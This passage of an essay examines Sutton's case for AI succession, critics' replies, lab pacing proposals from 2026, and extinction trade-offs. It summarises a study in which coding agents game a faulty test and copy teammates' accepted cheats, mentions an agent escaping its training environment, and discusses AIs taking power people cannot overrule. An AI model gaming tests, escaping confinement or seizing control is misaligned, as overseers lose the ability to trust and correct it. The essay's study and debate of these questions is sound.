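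He also says this requires agents with roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and a memory for who has cheated. They must also be unable to work out in every case whether cheating would benefit them, since rules such as "do not steal" are useful to agents who can't do that calculation each time. Millidge acknowledges that AIs might break these conditions. Disloyal generals and dishonest tax collectors have limited the size of human empires, but an AI could send out copies of itself instead. AIs might also merge, possibly until only one remained.

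Even if AIs met all the conditions for cooperation among themselves, humans would probably not meet the condition of equal power. One commenter on the talk said that people learned to cooperate with others of similar strength, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Another said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A commenter who defended Millidge's view granted that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

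Millidge wants to include humans through brain–computer interfaces, so they can exchange thoughts directly as AIs do. Sutton counts such augmented people among the successors, so this would give humans a share of power mainly by changing what they are.

### Whether today's agents police one another

Experiments with groups of present-day agents provide some evidence on mutual checking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, also called specification gaming, with about 20,000 agents using six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

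When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then tested several ways agents might restrain one another. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not say whether a cheat had passed, but 82% did when the check had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment, a single cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. This fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

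Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He put one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

These results are not evidence that AIs will form the kind of alliance Yudkowsky describes. The agents were not bargaining over the future and had nothing to gain by helping or stopping a cheat. Many seem to have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or as a method that worked. The results also come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

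Vaid's results are more relevant to whether many AIs would make independent mistakes. McCluskey considered the idea that a vast number of AIs with slightly wrong values might average out to what humans want, but he thought it wildly optimistic to expect their errors to be mostly unrelated. In Vaid's experiments, errors spread from agent to agent. About four-fifths of the agents ran on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, which makes them a fair stand-in for the future Sutton predicts, in which many minds share a single design.

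A more varied population might do better. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model is more reliable may depend on the setting.

Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Somebody has to write those tests and keep them hidden from the agents. It need not be a government, but humans can benefit from AIs checking one another only if the AIs cannot overrule whoever does this.

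## Whether succession is inevitable and whether it would be good

If AIs might stop cooperating, and other AIs might not restrain them, people could wait before building superintelligence. Sutton thinks people won't wait, because he considers succession inevitable. His argument has four steps, starting with the lack of any single human will and ending with the most intelligent things gaining power. He told Patel that all four seem "clear and sure to happen".

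Patel, an interviewer rather than an alignment researcher, accepted all four premises and the conclusion, and argued only about how people should feel about it. Mowshowitz, who wrote about the interview in September 2025, agreed with Sutton that futures dominated by AI could be good or bad, and that people should deliberately steer towards the good ones. But he denied that such a future is the only option, and he did not accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate. His account of Sutton is rather generous, since Sutton also finds it aggressive to insist on a particular future. Mowshowitz made his point about coordination only briefly, but history offers some support for it.

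### Whether people could agree to hold back

Sutton's first premise is true, but countries that disagree about how to run the world can still agree about one kind of weapon. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection, without a world government forcing them to.

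The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was less successful. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme. Even the missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

Sutton's argument requires only that superintelligence arrive eventually, so a thirty-year ban wouldn't refute it. But not all of his critics need a permanent ban. Someone like Byrnes, who wants a superintelligence that cares about people, could use those thirty years to find out how to build one.

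Whether a ban on superintelligence would turn out like the ban on missiles or the ban on germ weapons depends largely on whether inspectors could detect a violation. Today's most capable models come out of huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Sutton hopes to build an agent that needs only about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. If he succeeds, inspectors could not find every machine able to run such an agent, and his own work would have helped make his first premise much stronger.

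### What the labs proposed in 2026

The best recent evidence on coordination comes from the AI companies, which compete directly with one another. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Two of them went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months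 apart.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

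So competitors can hold back even at some disadvantage to themselves, but the evidence that they could do so for long is much weaker. Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify the consequences for a lab that broke the rules. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks reducing the risk that far would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one.

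Neither company wants to stop altogether. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. These positions are good evidence for Sutton's third premise, that researchers will not stop at human-level intelligence. OpenAI's limits would loosen as human abilities grow, so they might permit a world run by heavily augmented people, which Sutton counts as succession.

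Amodei also relies on a mechanism that Sutton ought to like. When a company attracts staff by adopting a safety practice, its rivals copy the practice to compete for the same people. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says it often works in a decentralized manner. But he also asks for legislation, so he evidently doesn't think it is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race, and that its safety standard is still "woefully inadequate".

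### What "eventually" leaves open

Sutton's second premise, that researchers will eventually figure out intelligence, has no date. In Shanghai in July 2026, he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence deeply by 2030 and a 50% chance that they will by 2040, as 金 (2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. By his estimate, there is an even chance that people have more than thirteen years to decide what to do with that understanding.

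Succession might come sooner if people can build superintelligence without understanding how it works. Labs already train models without knowing in detail how they work, and Amodei writes that AI is surpassing humans "in domain after domain". But Sutton would then lose one of his reasons to be proud of succession, which is that people understand what they design. Patel objected that a great deal of power would pass very fast to entities that people don't fully understand.

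Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, people can still influence what kind it is. Amodei says the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. One can accept this and still think, as Mowshowitz does, that Amodei is too optimistic about how much good choices can reduce the risk.

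### Whether the most intelligent must end up in power

The fourth premise gets its best support from comparing species. Humans decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live, and chimpanzees have no say. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide whether to use it. Sutton could answer that they were not much cleverer than the politicians who decided, whereas a superintelligence would be.

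Greater intelligence also need not bring power, because an intelligent agent may serve someone else's goals. Sutton likes to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and a LessWrong commenter on the Patel interview pointed out that the goals need not be the agent's own. A fund manager may control billions and understand markets far better than the clients do, but the money still belongs to the clients, who can take it back. An AI that managed resources on those terms would not be a successor. An AI that people could not overrule would be a successor even if it cared about them, though it would be much less frightening than one that did not.

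Sutton reasons from algorithms about what future AIs will be able to do, and Byrnes argues that one can reason about their motives in the same way. If Byrnes is right, the fourth premise is partly a prediction about what designers will choose to build.

Sutton's plans fit this reading, since he wants to raise robots that will serve human society. His institute is working with a Beijing company on a "robot kindergarten", where robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error would learn as small children do. He also told 金 that he expects robots to play a key role in caring for old people. If people can raise very intelligent robots to serve them, power does not have to pass to the robots.

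AI servants might not remain servants, and competition might slowly disempower humans even if every AI obeyed its owner. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, as far as he can tell, the alternatives to "handoverism", the plan of letting AIs take charge, are either worse or too unstable to last once superintelligence exists. The only option he prefers to handover is not building superintelligence. He thus accepts much of Sutton's fourth premise, and his hopes depend on coordination to avoid building it. Byrnes puts more hope in designing AIs that care.

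If each of Sutton's four steps has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That would make succession likely, but there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one step fails.

Believing that succession is inevitable can also help make it happen. Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who sees a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI. She says some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If every lab continues because it expects the others to, each may be right about the others, but all of them might still prefer an agreement to stop together.

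### From inevitable to good

Even if succession were certain to happen, its certainty would not be a reason to welcome it. Sutton mostly avoids arguing that way. He admits that succession could go badly, and he gives separate reasons for thinking positively about it, such as the scientific achievement and the new stage in the history of the universe. But a new stage need not be better than the one before it. Astronomers expect the sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day, which will be a major transition but not a good one.

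Patel tested another of Sutton's reasons, that people can regard AIs as part of humanity. He replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be quite concerned about handing power to them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway. But people who had no influence over the Nazis still had good reason to fear them.

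Sutton's other reason is that the present is bad enough to make change attractive. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. A Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what would replace him.

Patel then said it might be wrong for parents to plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel. But he thought they could raise both to be honest and to refuse to do harm, so that the children would behave decently if they ever gained power. He shared Sutton's doubt that any values are universal, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

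This seems a good answer, because parents who disagree about religion and politics mostly still want their children to keep promises. Despite his doubts about universal values, Sutton himself went on to propose a general principle, that change should be voluntary.

He also warns against people feeling entitled because they were here first. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to settle the next million years in advance, but a much weaker one to eight billion people who want to stay alive and keep some say over their lives. They would have that claim even if they had arrived second. And if it is aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way, a developer who builds a successor to everyone is also being aggressive.

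### What would make AIs our offspring

Sutton says that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, but he gives no test for when this would be reasonable. AIs are certainly ours in the sense that people make them, but the same is true of landmines. Making something may create a responsibility for what it does, but it is not a reason to put it in charge.

If a successor should resemble us, language models have a better claim to that role than the agents Sutton wants to build, because language models learn from human writing. Sutton's agents would have less need to resemble us the better his approach worked.

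Patel and Byrnes care most about shared values, but Sutton's side has a strong reply. One LessWrong commenter felt no more attached to a human civilization 10,000 years from now than to an AI one, and didn't expect either to be closer than the other to their present values. Sutton says something similar about children and their parents. Anyone who objects to AI successors but accepts humans of the far future has to explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that those humans, unless they had altered themselves a great deal, would still be born with affection and other social drives, whereas Sutton's agents would start with whatever reward function their designers gave them.

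Another reader asked the same commenter whether they would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot. The commenter replied that robots are not currently superior to babies in general, and doubted that existing robots have conscious experience. So consciousness seems to matter even to this defender of AI successors. Sutton's four premises concern intelligence and power, and none guarantees that the successors will be conscious.

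The exchange took place under an essay against successionism. Its main target is Faggella, the podcast host who interviewed Sutton in 2024. The essayist imagines someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones, which together would provide more greenness and more birds. A commenter answered that plastic plants would obviously be worse, and described a forest that would be better, with trees the size of redwoods, wolves that never attack people, and no mosquitoes. They would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere, but would not want it to replace every other forest.

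The same commenter then imagined a person who gets to know a compassionate, intelligent and poetic AI and wants it as a descendant instead of having biological children. This is probably the most attractive version of Sutton's view. But it is a private choice about one AI the person knows well, whereas Sutton predicts that AIs will gain power over people who never chose them.

### Whether succession could be voluntary

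Sutton's wish that change be voluntary fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable. Consent means little if refusing would change nothing.

Sutton could reply that succession is inevitable for humanity as a whole, while individuals would remain free to augment themselves, work with AIs, or do neither. But succession changes who holds most of the power, including for people who object. A majority vote would impose the result on a minority, and some authority would have to carry it out. Requiring unanimous consent would let a single objector stop it. If succession came through millions of private decisions instead, perhaps nobody would be forced at any particular step, but the objectors would still end up in a world run by AIs.

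At best, people who objected to succession might live like the Amish in the United States, who keep their own way of life in a country they don't run. In 1972 the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from compulsory schooling after the eighth grade. The Amish can live like this because a much stronger society tolerates them and obeys its own courts. Objectors to succession would similarly need AIs that respected their refusal, and Byrnes complains that nobody knows how to build such AIs.

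The essay against successionism offers the objectors a different defence by encouraging a certain "territoriality", in which people may protect their own place in the world without first proving that they deserve it. The commenter who described the better forest replied that lab employees and AIs could claim the same right to pursue their own goals, and that succession would then happen anyway. A rule against aggression would not necessarily prevent succession, since AIs might gain control without violating anyone's property rights.

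### Extinction and the value of AI successors

Voluntary succession would rule out killing people, but Sutton has also asked whether human extinction would be so bad, which has led critics to wonder whether he wants it. Byrnes suspects that Sutton thinks extinction would be bad but worth risking to avoid a permanent dictatorship. In that case, Sutton would have a reason to change his mind if the risk turned out to be high or avoidable.

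A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defends a more careful position of this kind. The writer considers human extinction a devastating tragedy and does not want AIs to replace anyone by force. But if AIs built a valuable civilization afterwards, extinction would not destroy all the value of the future. The writer therefore rejects the idea that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. Slowing AI down also leads to deaths, because it delays medical progress.

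About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these rough assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. The writer's position could therefore support or oppose a delay, depending on how much safer the delay would make AI.

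Another forum member worried that this reasoning comes close to excusing genocide whenever the replacements would be better off. The writer replied that killing eight billion people would still be horrifying, which answers much of that objection. But the defence also depends on the assumption that AIs could have lives of real value, and nobody knows whether they could.

If AIs could suffer, permanent human control might be a serious wrong. One LessWrong commenter who defended Faggella asked what would happen if keeping humans in control caused AIs enormous suffering. Such suffering would be a strong reason to treat AIs well, and perhaps to share power with them, but not to replace people. The commenter would probably still choose human empowerment over the likely alternatives for now, and wants a long period of reflection on what should come next.
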